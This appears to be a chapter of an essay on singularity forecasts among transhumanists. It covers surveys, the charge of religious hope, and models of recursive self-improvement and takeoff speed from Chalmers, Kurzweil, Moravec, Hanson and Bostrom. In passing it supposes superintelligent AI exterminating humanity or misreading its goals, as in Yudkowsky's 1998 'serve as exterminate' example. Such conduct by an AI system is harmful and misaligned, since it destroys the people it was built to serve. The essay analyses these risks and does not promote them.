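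Yudkowsky's scenario has two stages, and only the second is sudden. In the first, which he called the Horizon, people or machines that are superhuman in at least one area begin to speed up progress and disrupt society. This could go on for a generation. Towards the end, someone spends perhaps less than a year writing a "seed" AI, a program able to improve itself, and the process that follows may be over in a fraction of a second. Anyone living through a full Horizon would have decades of warning. But Yudkowsky considered those decades very dangerous because of the weapons that nanotechnology would make possible, and he hoped that a seed AI would cut them short.

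He wore T-shirts printed with the words "Singularity 2005", a date he described as a target and not a prediction. Like Vinge, he guessed that the singularity would happen between 2005 and 2030, but he would not have been surprised if it had happened the next day. He would have put the chance of a singularity at 5 per cent when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat first ran EURISKO, an early program that could revise its own rules of thumb.

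Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge admitted that this resonated strongly with him emotionally, and he took the feeling as a reason for caution. He noted that many of the most successful ideologies had paired these two claims, whether or not they were true, though he added that sometimes they are.

An earlier essay by Yudkowsky had given a firmer date. According to Goertzel, the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) supposed that AIs would take over the research that makes computers faster. The next doubling of speed would then take two years, the one after it a year, the next six months, and so on. Yudkowsky's figures put the end of the series in 2021, but no singularity occurred that year. Goertzel says Yudkowsky had repudiated parts of the essay by 2001 but does not say which parts, so the retraction does not show that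 he had stopped expecting a sudden break.

Yudkowsky reversed his advice about how to build AI. In 1998 he wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that his first loyalty was to it, not to humanity. He wanted an AI's goals to rest on logic alone. He thought it a hideously bad idea to impose arbitrary goals such as serving people, because the AI might come to interpret "humans" as robots and "serve" as exterminate. In 2000 he led the founding of the Singularity Institute, which set out to create an AI that would reliably be friendly to human beings. Goertzel remembers him as more excited than frightened at first. Over the years Yudkowsky became more impressed by how hard it was to define friendliness, and to make an AI keep its goals while it grew far more intelligent than its makers. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book about superintelligence called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone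 Dies*.

### Who has changed his mind

Bostrom's views changed in much the same direction. In 1998 he wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. According to Goertzel's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, a terrible outcome such as the extermination of humanity is very likely unless the builders meet extremely particular conditions. His view on speed changed much less. He thought the gap between human-level AI and a radically superhuman one was more likely to be years than decades, which is broadly consistent with what he had written in the symposium.

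Goertzel, who worked on building general AI, agreed with Bostrom about the gap but thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger. In 2015 he expected human-level AI in one to two decades, and a world-transforming event well within sixteen years of that.

Kurzweil has changed his forecast the least. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he gave the same dates, 2029 and 2045, as he had nineteen years earlier. Hanson also kept his position, and defended it against Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Vinge, who had set a deadline of 2030, died in 2024.

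The largest changes of mind among these people were therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be, not how suddenly it would arrive. Bostrom, for example, seems to have become much more frightened of superintelligence while keeping roughly the same estimate of how long the transition would take. The two questions are easy to confuse because a sudden transition would leave less time to correct mistakes.

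### Polls of transhumanists

These ten writers are a poor sample of transhumanists because they are few and all men, even though surveys of the movement regularly find that about nine in ten respondents are male. Several organisations have polled transhumanists, but none asked exactly the same question as Bostrom.

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 to find ten statements that people could use to identify themselves as transhumanists. More than 1,100 people replied, about 45 per cent of them in the United States, according to the sociologist Hughes (2007) in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*. Some 95 per cent of respondents believed in a right to extend their capacities with technology, 92 per cent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 78 per cent would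 consider uploading their minds if they could not otherwise go on as conscious persons. None of the ten statements mentions a singularity or predicts when anything will happen, which fits Bostrom's claim that people could be transhumanists without expecting one. Many respondents may still have expected one, because the tenth statement had 76 per cent support, and a prediction that 70 per cent accepted would not have made the list.

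In a later survey by the association, almost a third of the members who took part predicted that emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reports this result without giving the number of respondents. Reynolds, a critic of the movement, took it to mean that a large minority was happy to promote technologies it expected to do great harm. The question is too vague to support that conclusion, and it is not much better as a measure of belief in the singularity. A member who expected a good singularity might have said no because of the word "cataclysmic", and one who feared a war with engineered viruses might have said yes without thinking about AI.

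The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Hughes directed, put almost the same statement to its own audience a few years later, with 2050 as the date. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reported that almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and "singularitarianism" to some extent, and that a quarter supported transhumanism alone. Only 52 per cent of singularitarianism's supporters expected the abrupt change, compared with 31 per cent of the others. If about half of the respondents were singularitarians, roughly four in ten of all respondents expected it. Hughes, who gives no sample size either, concluded that it was unclear what supporters of singularitarianism had in mind. Nearly half of them did not accept the sudden version, or at least not the statement's description of it or the 2050 date.

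A larger share chose the singularity when a question did not mention abruptness. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) describes a survey that the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, paid for in July 2012 and that drew 818 responses in just over a week. Asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5 per cent of respondents chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity" and 25.8 per cent chose slow progress. Most of the rest expected people to spread through the solar system, and nearly 4 per cent expected extinction.

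Pellissier found his respondents largely by asking well-connected transhumanists to share his survey on social media, so enthusiasts for the singularity may have been overrepresented. One editor, Amara Angelica, declined to post a link because she had concerns about privacy and the survey's methodology. The answer choices were also odd, since someone might well expect both a singularity and colonies around Saturn.

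Two other sources contain no usable figure. In 2009 Mike Treder of the same institute announced that only 6 per cent of its readers agreed that a singularity was certain before the middle of the century. A reader then pointed out that the polling software measured each statement's popularity relative to the others, and Treder (2009) withdrew the number in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*. In *The Singularity*, John (2016) asked readers how transhumanists as a whole rated Kurzweil's forecast, but conducted no poll. John himself expected small steps to lead to big changes and could not believe in a single event that altered history from then on.

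The surveys reached different people in different years, so they can't establish a trend, but their results match Bostrom's view that the movement was divided. About 30 to 40 per cent of respondents expected an abrupt upheaval by a stated date, whereas more than half chose the singularity when the question left out abruptness and allowed up to a century. One would expect this difference if many people shared More's or Kurzweil's idea of a singularity instead of Vinge's.

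### The charge of religious hope

Some transhumanists suspected that the sudden version was popular for a bad reason, because it offered what religion had offered before. They were accusing others in the movement of waiting for the Rapture, the moment when many evangelical Christians believe God will carry the faithful up to heaven. This was a serious accusation because most transhumanists were not religious. Hughes reports that in the association's survey, 62 per cent described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, and 93 per cent expected human progress to come from human accomplishment instead of divine intervention.

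Max More compared the singularity to religious belief in both of his discussions of the subject. In 1998 he wrote that it combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world, and that the idea deserved critical examination because it was so attractive. In 2002, in a conversation with Kurzweil, he warned that Vinge's line about the old rules vanishing in the blink of an eye came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". He thought the danger was greatest when people imagined the singularity as a definite moment that other people's work would inevitably bring about. He called those who simply waited for it "Passive Singularitarians". He had already met a distressing number of people who wanted to live for centuries but apparently neither exercised nor ate healthily, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died.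 The only benefit he saw in this attitude was that it might replace even less reasonable beliefs.

In the symposium, David Brin placed the singularity in a long history of hopes for a higher state. People had always sought one through prayer, meditation or moral discipline, he wrote, and in the last century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill. Among them he counted Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, the enthusiasts of the 1950s who promised nuclear energy too cheap to meter, and the people who in the 1970s and 1980s wanted to build colonies in space. These movements often showed a kind of contempt for contemporary society, which does not always treat bright philosophers or nerds well.

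Brin then said he believed a singularity was highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity would need a rapid increase in wisdom to survive them. That may be an excellent reason to want a singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely. Brin had fallen into the habit he was describing, though he also pointed to real evidence that people were becoming better educated.

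Sandberg, whom Broderick quoted in the symposium, worried about how the idea of the singularity would affect people's behaviour. He thought it fitted "too well with our memetic receptors", meaning that human minds readily accept ideas of this kind, and that people who saw the singularity as destiny might feel helpless before something all-powerful and inevitable. Broderick thought it a pity that the forecast dates fell so close to those proposed by the superstitious, and he asked whether the whole idea might be no better than a cargo cult. Sullivan criticised Yudkowsky directly, writing that he had seen nothing to show that belief in minds whose thoughts were intrinsically beyond human understanding was more than religious faith.

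Yudkowsky's own writing had made this charge easy to bring. One of his names for the last stage of the singularity was the "Techno-Rapture", and he wrote about emotional acceptance, the loss of self and a transfer of allegiance more like a convert than a forecaster. Vinge was more guarded, but he suspected that he too had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He wrote that any thinker who denied having such a bias was at least deceiving himself.

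In 2013 Hughes accepted that rapid advances in AI were plausible, but thought that people overestimated the chance of a hard takeoff because of the "millennialist" beliefs surrounding the singularity. (Millennialism is the expectation of a coming age of perfection, usually after a great upheaval.) He noticed something similar on the political left, where the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order has a long history. In his survey, 58 per cent of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else.

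Kurzweil's reply to More was ingenious but weak as an argument. He said that the human longing for salvation is not necessarily irrational, and that perhaps people have it "precisely to anticipate the Singularity". In that case religion had hijacked the singularity, and not the other way round. Kurzweil did not explain how people thousands of years ago could have acquired a longing because of an event in the twenty-first century, and anyone who doubts that the event will happen has no reason to accept that the longing points to it. He did share More's dislike of passivity, because technology might go badly wrong on the way.

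He did not need so bold an answer, because the reason someone holds a belief does not determine whether it is true. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years, and a critic in 1900 could have said correctly that the inventors of flying machines were in the grip of an ancient fantasy. The Wright brothers flew three years later. The fantasy did not affect their chances of success, which depended on lift, weight and engine power. Likewise, the speed of a transition to superintelligence depends on how machines improve and how quickly the world can use them.

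The origin of a belief matters when the belief is used as evidence. If people accept the sudden version mainly because it comforts or thrills them, then their number and the strength of their conviction are very little evidence that it is true. This is one reason a poll in which most transhumanists predict a singularity is weak support for one. Max More was also right that such an attractive idea needs closer checking than a dull one, since its admirers are likely to overlook its faults.

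But the charge of wishful thinking does not fit everyone who expected a sudden break. Vinge expected a hard takeoff but hoped for a soft one, so his view of its speed, at least, was not wishful. Hughes, who made the charge against the singularitarians, wanted governments and citizens to control the new technologies, and he remarked that gradual change would be easier to control democratically than a sudden break. An opponent could accuse him of wishful thinking too, but neither accusation is much evidence against a forecast.

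## The argument that self-improving machines would cause a sudden break

The case for a sudden singularity has to rest on an argument, and most of its supporters have used some form of the same one. It starts from Good's intelligence explosion. To conclude that the explosion would be sudden, one needs further premises about time, which writers on the singularity have often left unstated. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

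1. People will build human-level AI.
2. Designing AI is one of the tasks it can do.
3. A better designer can make a still better designer.
4. Each round of improvement gains at least as much as the last and takes less time.
5. Nothing outside the loop holds it back.

If all of this is true, machines will go from human-level intelligence to far beyond it and remake the world within a very short time.

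The second premise follows almost directly from the first, because human-level AI can by definition do the intellectual work of a capable human, and capable humans already design AI. But even if each machine can design a better designer than itself, the result need not be superintelligence, because the improvements might shrink. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the example of a 10 per cent gain that leads to a 5 per cent gain, then to one of 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in this series is a better designer than its maker, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the machine that started the series.

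Superintelligence follows if the gains don't shrink, but it may take a long time. If each machine needs five years to design a successor that is 10 per cent better, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 rounds, or about 245 years. The transhumanists who doubted that there would be a sudden singularity could accept this.

A sudden break also requires the rounds to get shorter, and how quickly they shorten matters. If the first round takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds ten years, however many rounds there are. But if the later rounds take a half of five years, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the total has no upper limit, even though each round is shorter than the last. In that case 49 rounds take about 22 years, and a thousand take about 37. The length of the first round matters too. If the rounds halve in length but the first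 lasts fifty years, the whole process takes a century.

The last premise covers everything else that might cause delay. Designers may have to wait for experiments, new chips or permission, and even a finished superintelligence has to act on a world that may respond slowly. Max More objected mostly to this premise.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. His paper brought the argument to academic philosophers, and he wanted to state it precisely enough that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

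- There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go on.

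Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

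The extension premise depends on how people get to human-level AI. Chalmers thinks they will probably use an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as he points out, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. A more accurate brain emulation would not be much more intelligent either. But designers can usually extend a learning algorithm by improving it and training it for longer.

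The amplification premise is a more careful form of Good's argument. Chalmers requires every machine after the first AI+ to exceed its creator's intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its own creator's. Enough steps of this size lead to superintelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his definition rules out such a series. This is correct, but it leaves open whether real machines could keep making improvements of the required size.

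Chalmers calls the claim that they could the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He finds it plausible because small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers thought that the success of his argument might depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his paper focused on it. The record of research in many fields has since provided evidence about it.

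A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley showed why the thesis needs evidence by describing a superteacher, better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain might set a limit. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that engineers can enlarge a machine but can't enlarge a pupil. The argument then depends on a fact about machines as well as on the point that designing them is an intellectual activity.

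Chalmers also considers what happens if intelligence is not a single thing. A machine might become better and better at programming without becoming much better at science, diplomacy or war. An explosion in one ability would then matter only to the extent that other abilities rose with it, or that a machine brilliant at programming could write other programs with those abilities.

Chalmers's conclusion implies little about speed. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. If AI+ arrived in 2100 and superintelligence in 2150, all three of his premises could be true without any sudden change. He chose these periods to be conservative, and thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Hanson, one of the commentators, complained that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because people were becoming more intelligent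 anyway. Chalmers replied that the rise in average IQ scores, about three points a decade, would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the difference between a mouse and a human. This is a good answer, but it also confirms that the conclusion is interesting mainly for its dates.

To get a faster transition, Chalmers adds the premise that machines beyond human level will run on much faster hardware than the brain. That could make the change sudden even if the rounds of improvement never got shorter. If machines did ten years of design work in each four-day round, and each round improved them by 10 per cent, a hundredfold improvement would take about six and a half months.

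The hardware might also keep getting faster, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. He credits the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Either explosion could happen without the other. If they happened together, and machines needed two years of subjective time to make successors twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, there would be infinitely many generations within four years. Without the doubling of speed, the same intelligence gains would continue for ever at one step every two years.

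### Vinge's simulations and the exchange on timing

Vinge had given a different reason for speed in 1993, and he repeated it in his reply to Bostrom. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because a new design can be tested only by whether real animals survive with it. People can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers can run such simulations faster than brains. Vinge concluded that machines would bring an era as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals, and that they would create still more intelligent successors even faster.

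On 7 September 1998, Hanson asked the Extropians list what this meant. He took it to mean that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved, including brains. He saw two problems with this if progress is measured as economists measure it, by the growth of world output. Growth had become enormously faster over the past hundred thousand years without any speedup in human brains, and it had hardly sped up in the twentieth century even though computers had become enormously faster. Even if the general claim was right, Vinge still had to say how much faster progress becomes when processors speed up, because otherwise no date or duration follows.

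Hal Finney defended Vinge the same day, in a message in the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He thought the relationship was probably not so simple. Computer simulations could be faster, larger and more detailed than anything a mind can hold, and there might be a threshold below which they made little difference. The world's computers could still have been too weak in 1998 to affect growth. But if their total power kept rising, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow a thousandfold, then a millionfold.

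Hanson found this a plausible way to think about growth. He calculated that if total computing power kept increasing at its current rate even after it dominated the economy, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. Such an economy would grow by an astonishing 41 per cent a year, but it would still take about twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is closer to More's surge than to a change in the blink of an eye.

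Hanson's history shows that progress depends on more than speed of thought, which may not even have been the most important factor. But it doesn't show that machines a million times faster than people would make no difference, because no machine has ever thought that fast. Finney's threshold explains why the past might be a poor guide. It also weakens his own side's case, because if fast computers have an effect only above some unknown threshold, the record so far cannot support Vinge's forecast either. That leaves Vinge with one precedent, the rise of humankind, and progress was slow for most of human history.

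### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky's version of the argument does not require human-level AI at the start. A seed AI could in principle be hopeless at conversation, science and politics, as long as it was good enough at programming to improve its own design. Chalmers accepts that a system far below human level could reach superintelligence if it could improve itself. He thinks people are the clearest case of a system with that kind of ability, and that it is not obvious whether anything less intelligent would have it.

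If such a program is possible, the first two premises are easier to satisfy, and people might also get less warning. A research group could start with an unimpressive program that improves itself past human level, even if no one had set out to build a human-level machine.

In September 1998 Yudkowsky described how he thought the feedback would work. A program that makes its own code more efficient frees computing power that it can use to look for more improvements. Better chips also give a machine more intelligence for designing the next chips. He believed that with a computer as powerful as the brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow one hour to one year later. He said his confidence came from thinking he could personally do it, which is hard for anyone else to check.

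Hanson called Yudkowsky's earlier scenario, in which AIs double the speed of computers at ever shorter intervals, the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. But he did not believe that the speed of improvement depended so directly on the amount of thinking applied to it. He didn't expect computers to double in speed in half the time if companies doubled the number of people working on hardware. He also doubted that assigning lots of people to computer research in 1700 would have helped much.

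Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that it was unrealistic, mainly because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. His main point was that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. He wrote that positive feedback speeds things up enormously and tends to carry them to extremes.

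Damien Sullivan pointed out that feedback of this kind already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and test the next, and probably could not have designed current chips without earlier ones. He expected computers to take over more of the work, but saw no reason why this would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential."

### When feedback becomes explosive

Sullivan's question has a mathematical answer. Let *W* be the ability of the machines, and suppose that it grows at a rate that depends only on its present level:

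d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*p*

The left side is the rate at which *W* increases. The feedback exponent *p* measures how strongly present ability affects that rate. If *p* is 0, ability makes no difference and *W* rises in a straight line. If *p* is above 0, more able machines improve faster, which creates positive feedback.

If *p* = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *p* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. Starting from 1, *W* becomes infinite at time 1/(*p* − 1). The table shows how long machines take to make a first and then a second thousandfold gain in ability. The fourth column rescales the times so that the first gain always takes ten years.

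| *p* | First thousandfold gain (time units) | Next thousandfold gain (time units) | Next gain, if the first takes ten years | When *W* becomes infinite (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 | 1,937 | 316 years | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | Ten years | Never |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Five years | 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.001 | Less than four days | 1 |

Yudkowsky was therefore right that machines which help to improve themselves progress faster than machines which do not. But feedback alone does not bring about an explosion. At *p* = 0.5 there is plenty of feedback, yet the second thousandfold gain takes more than thirty times as long as the first. Money in a savings account also grows by positive feedback without ever becoming infinite.

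Suppose that a machine twice as able does twice as much research in a year. If each unit of research adds a fixed amount to the machine's ability, growth is exponential (*p* = 1). If each unit adds a fixed percentage, growth is explosive (*p* = 2), because a better machine does more research and also gains more from each unit. Yudkowsky's scenario is explosive because two subjective years of work always double the speed, however fast the computers already are.

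Hanson described a common picture of the same process, in which a single engineer works on making itself 1 per cent smarter and the task never gets harder. If the first improvement takes a month and each later one goes 1 per cent faster, the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 months, or about eight and a half years. Each step is modest, and the extreme result depends on the assumption that the task stays equally hard. Whether anything like that assumption is true is an empirical question.

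The equation also doesn't specify the length of the time unit. At *p* = 1 there is no mathematical singularity, but if one unit is a day, the machines become a thousand times more able every week. At *p* = 2 there is a singularity, but if one unit is a century, the first thousandfold gain takes almost a hundred years and the next takes about five weeks. So a person who expects exponential growth may expect a very sudden change, while one who expects explosive growth may expect nothing unusual for several generations.

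### Kurzweil and Moravec look for the boundary

Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had found the same boundary in correspondence in 1999. Kurzweil included the result in his conversation with More, and the equations appear in the printed text. He began with *V*, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Without the constants, *V* = *W* and d*W*/d*t* = *V*. This is the case *p* = 1, so both grow exponentially.

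Moravec thought this too pessimistic, because separate inventions multiply one another's effects. A better sorting algorithm might give the same result with half the computation, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of circuits, and a better manufacturing process might fit twice as many circuits into the same space. Together, the three would make a computer eight times as powerful. If every new piece of knowledge worked like this, computing power would grow exponentially with knowledge, so that *V* = exp(*W*). The solution is *V* = −1/*t*, with time counted backwards from a singularity at *t* = 0. Computing power in Moravec's model rises very slowly at first, and Kurzweil noted that someone who looked at the curve around *t* = −1 might mistake it for an ordinary exponential.

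The two men agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Moravec accepted that new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and that searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computation. He therefore tried weaker assumptions, such as that computing power grows exponentially with the square root of knowledge, or with its fourth root, and still found a singularity. It appeared somewhere between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*², where he would have expected moderate growth.

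Moravec found this region hard to analyse, but the table shows that any power of *W* above 1 produces a singularity. Logarithms locate the boundary more closely. If *V* = *W* × log *W*, growth is faster than exponential but finite at every date, while if *V* = *W* × (log *W*)², it becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast for any computer to calculate. These examples don't support his guess, because both curves have exact formulas.

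Kurzweil then found that a small change to his cautious model produces a singularity. He had assumed that the computing power of each machine rises in proportion to knowledge, *W*. If spending on computers rises in the same way, total computing power, *V*, is *W* × *W*, and there is a singularity. He gives the solution as *W* = tan(*t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = π/2. This is correct for the equation he uses, d*W*/d*t* = *V* + 1. He describes that equation with the words "as before", but the earlier version had no "+ 1". The extra term lets knowledge grow from nothing, and the singularity does not depend on it.

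Kurzweil concluded that the difference between the singularity as a "wall" and as a "surge" comes from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He found infinite growth hard to imagine, so he assumed that the real formulas stop just short of it.

The mathematics supports him about the assumptions, but models with slightly different assumptions can also differ very little in practice. With *p* = 1, growth never becomes infinite, while with *p* = 1.01 it does so after 100 time units. When the second curve gets ten times as high as the first, after about 20 units, the first has already grown nearly 500 million-fold. Well before the two models differed in any important way, people living in either would have seen their world transformed, or growth would have reached a physical limit. Whether growth becomes infinite in a finite time therefore matters a great deal when *p* is near 2, but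 hardly at all when it is barely above 1.

Kurzweil makes an algebraic slip in arguing that computing power follows a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He assumes that spending on computers grows exponentially, independently of knowledge. His equation does give a double exponential, but the solution he prints has the form (*b*^*ct*)^*dt*, which simplifies to *b*^(*cdt*²), an exponential of *t*². Over equal periods, the growth rate of a double exponential might rise from 10 per cent to 20, 40 and 80 per cent, while that of the printed formula would rise from 10 per cent to 20, 30 and 40 per cent.

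The slip does not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he made them with another formula, fitted to data on twentieth-century computers. The second formula is a true double exponential, with a doubling time that falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000. Because neither the correct solution nor the misprinted one ever becomes infinite, Kurzweil could regard his model as a surge and call it the conservative view.

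### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the same ideas into a short formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from human engineers or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort achieves little.

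The formula can be connected with the feedback exponent *p* by assuming that the machine does nearly all the work on itself and that its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, *p* is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, *p* is 0.5. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, *p* is 2. On these assumptions, growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if the machine gets easier to improve as it improves.

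Bostrom argued for something milder, so he did not need such an extreme assumption. He thought a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) was more likely than a slow one (decades or centuries), though he did not rule out a slow one. He expected optimization power to increase sharply. A project that came close to human level would attract money and talented people, and later the system itself would begin to contribute. At a point he called the crossover, the system would do more to improve itself than everyone else did, and from then on each gain would add to the effort behind the next.

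He also gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low just when this happened. The last obstacle might be a single missing idea, and finding it could enable abilities that the rest of the system was ready to support. A system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb a library's worth of knowledge. If the software came later than the hardware, people might already own enough computers to run it very fast or in many copies. Following Yudkowsky, Bostrom also argued that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is probably small compared with the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence, so a machine might cross the whole human range quickly.

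Most of these reasons concern a gain that a machine can make only once, such as the large gain from reading every book. Such a gain could carry a system rapidly past human level without making the next stage any easier. Some of the potential gains have also shrunk since 2014, because developers have trained large language models on much of the public internet and run them in enormous data centres. The first human-level system will therefore probably have less unused text and hardware to draw on.

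The argument from optimization power does not have this weakness, since it describes a lasting change in who does the work. However, it predicts a fast takeoff only if recalcitrance does not rise too steeply, and the formula cannot show whether it will. Bostrom has no unit for intelligence, and without one nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from the progress it is supposed to explain. The formula is useful mainly for sorting the reasons on each side. Bostrom's preferred range is also very wide. A five-year takeoff would count as moderate, and many people living through it would not find it especially sudden.

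### Why nothing becomes infinite

No machine can become infinitely intelligent in a finite time, because it would have only finite energy and its parts could not exchange signals faster than light. Chalmers says that if present physics is right, self-improvement cannot go on without limit. If an equation predicts an infinite quantity by a certain date, it is sensible to conclude that the equation will no longer apply by then. Vinge meant "singularity" as a metaphor, taken from general relativity, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one.

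The equation may still be roughly right until then, and that can be enough for a sudden break. Suppose that *p* = 2, that machines become 1,000 times as able in the first ten years, and that physical limits stop them at a million times their starting ability. The second factor of 1,000 then takes less than four days, after which progress ends with the machines' ability still finite.

The result would be very different if the limit were only five times the starting level. Machines would reach it after 0.8 time units with *p* = 2 and after 1.6 with *p* = 1, so explosive growth would only halve the time. Anyone who argues for a dramatic explosion therefore has to assume that there is a lot of room above human intelligence. Chalmers thinks there is, because evolution was not directed at the greatest possible intelligence and is unlikely to have stopped close to it by chance.

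Whether the gains look proportionate also depends on what *W* measures. Chalmers points out that one can always choose a different scale of intelligence, such as a logarithmic one, on which they no longer do. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so two people who agree about every event could disagree about whether intelligence was accelerating. They would still agree about when each event happened, such as a machine proving a famous theorem in March and designing a working fusion reactor in April.

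Chalmers argued in his reply to the commentators that speed might produce much of the singularity's effect even if intelligence soon reached a ceiling. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second as much as the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would far surpass any human, even if a human genius could have had each of its thoughts. But the Manhattan Project also had to refine uranium and build factories, and faster thinking would not have sped up the uranium supply.

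## Whether each improvement is harder than the last

The argument for a sudden break assumes that each round of self-improvement gains at least as much as the last and takes less time. The main reason to doubt this, which Hanson gave in the 1998 symposium, is that people make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder as people get better at making them.

Hanson gave several examples. Schooling eventually adds less and less to what a person can produce because schools teach the most valuable ideas first, even though learning how to learn should make students smarter at an increasing rate. Factory workers speed up with practice along a power law, so someone who has made a thousand parts must make another thousand to gain as much, in percentage terms, as they gained from making the second part. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating.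 Computers made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law continued at the same pace because, he thought, the design work had become harder.

None of these cases led to runaway improvement, but the feedback in most of them was weak. A pupil who becomes cleverer puts hardly any of the extra ability into improving schools, and nobody can rebuild their own brain. Chip design is the closest parallel to a self-improving machine because engineers use computers to design better ones, though the computers have done only part of the work.

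Hanson also argued that faster minds would bring a jump in output, not faster growth. If computers do their calculations in half the time, some kinds of production become cheaper, but each speedup lowers costs only once. Suppose the saving raises world output by 10 per cent in an economy that grows at 3 per cent a year. Output is then about three years ahead of schedule and goes on growing at 3 per cent. Hanson allowed that growth might speed up as the economy gets larger. But this would have been happening for millennia, so it is no reason to expect more acceleration than history already shows.

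He was right about a single speedup, but Good and Yudkowsky had in mind a series in which each speedup helps produce the next, so the outcome depends on how large each successive speedup is. Max More doubted that reaching human level would start such a series, because people already have human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone smarter. One AI might think much faster than one person, but people can get a similar effect by dividing a problem among many researchers. This comparison slightly understates AI's advantage, because an engineer can change software and run it again the next day, which a scientist can't do with a living brain. That doesn't answer More's other point, that faster thinking may not achieve much without better ideas about intelligence.

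### Good ideas become harder to find

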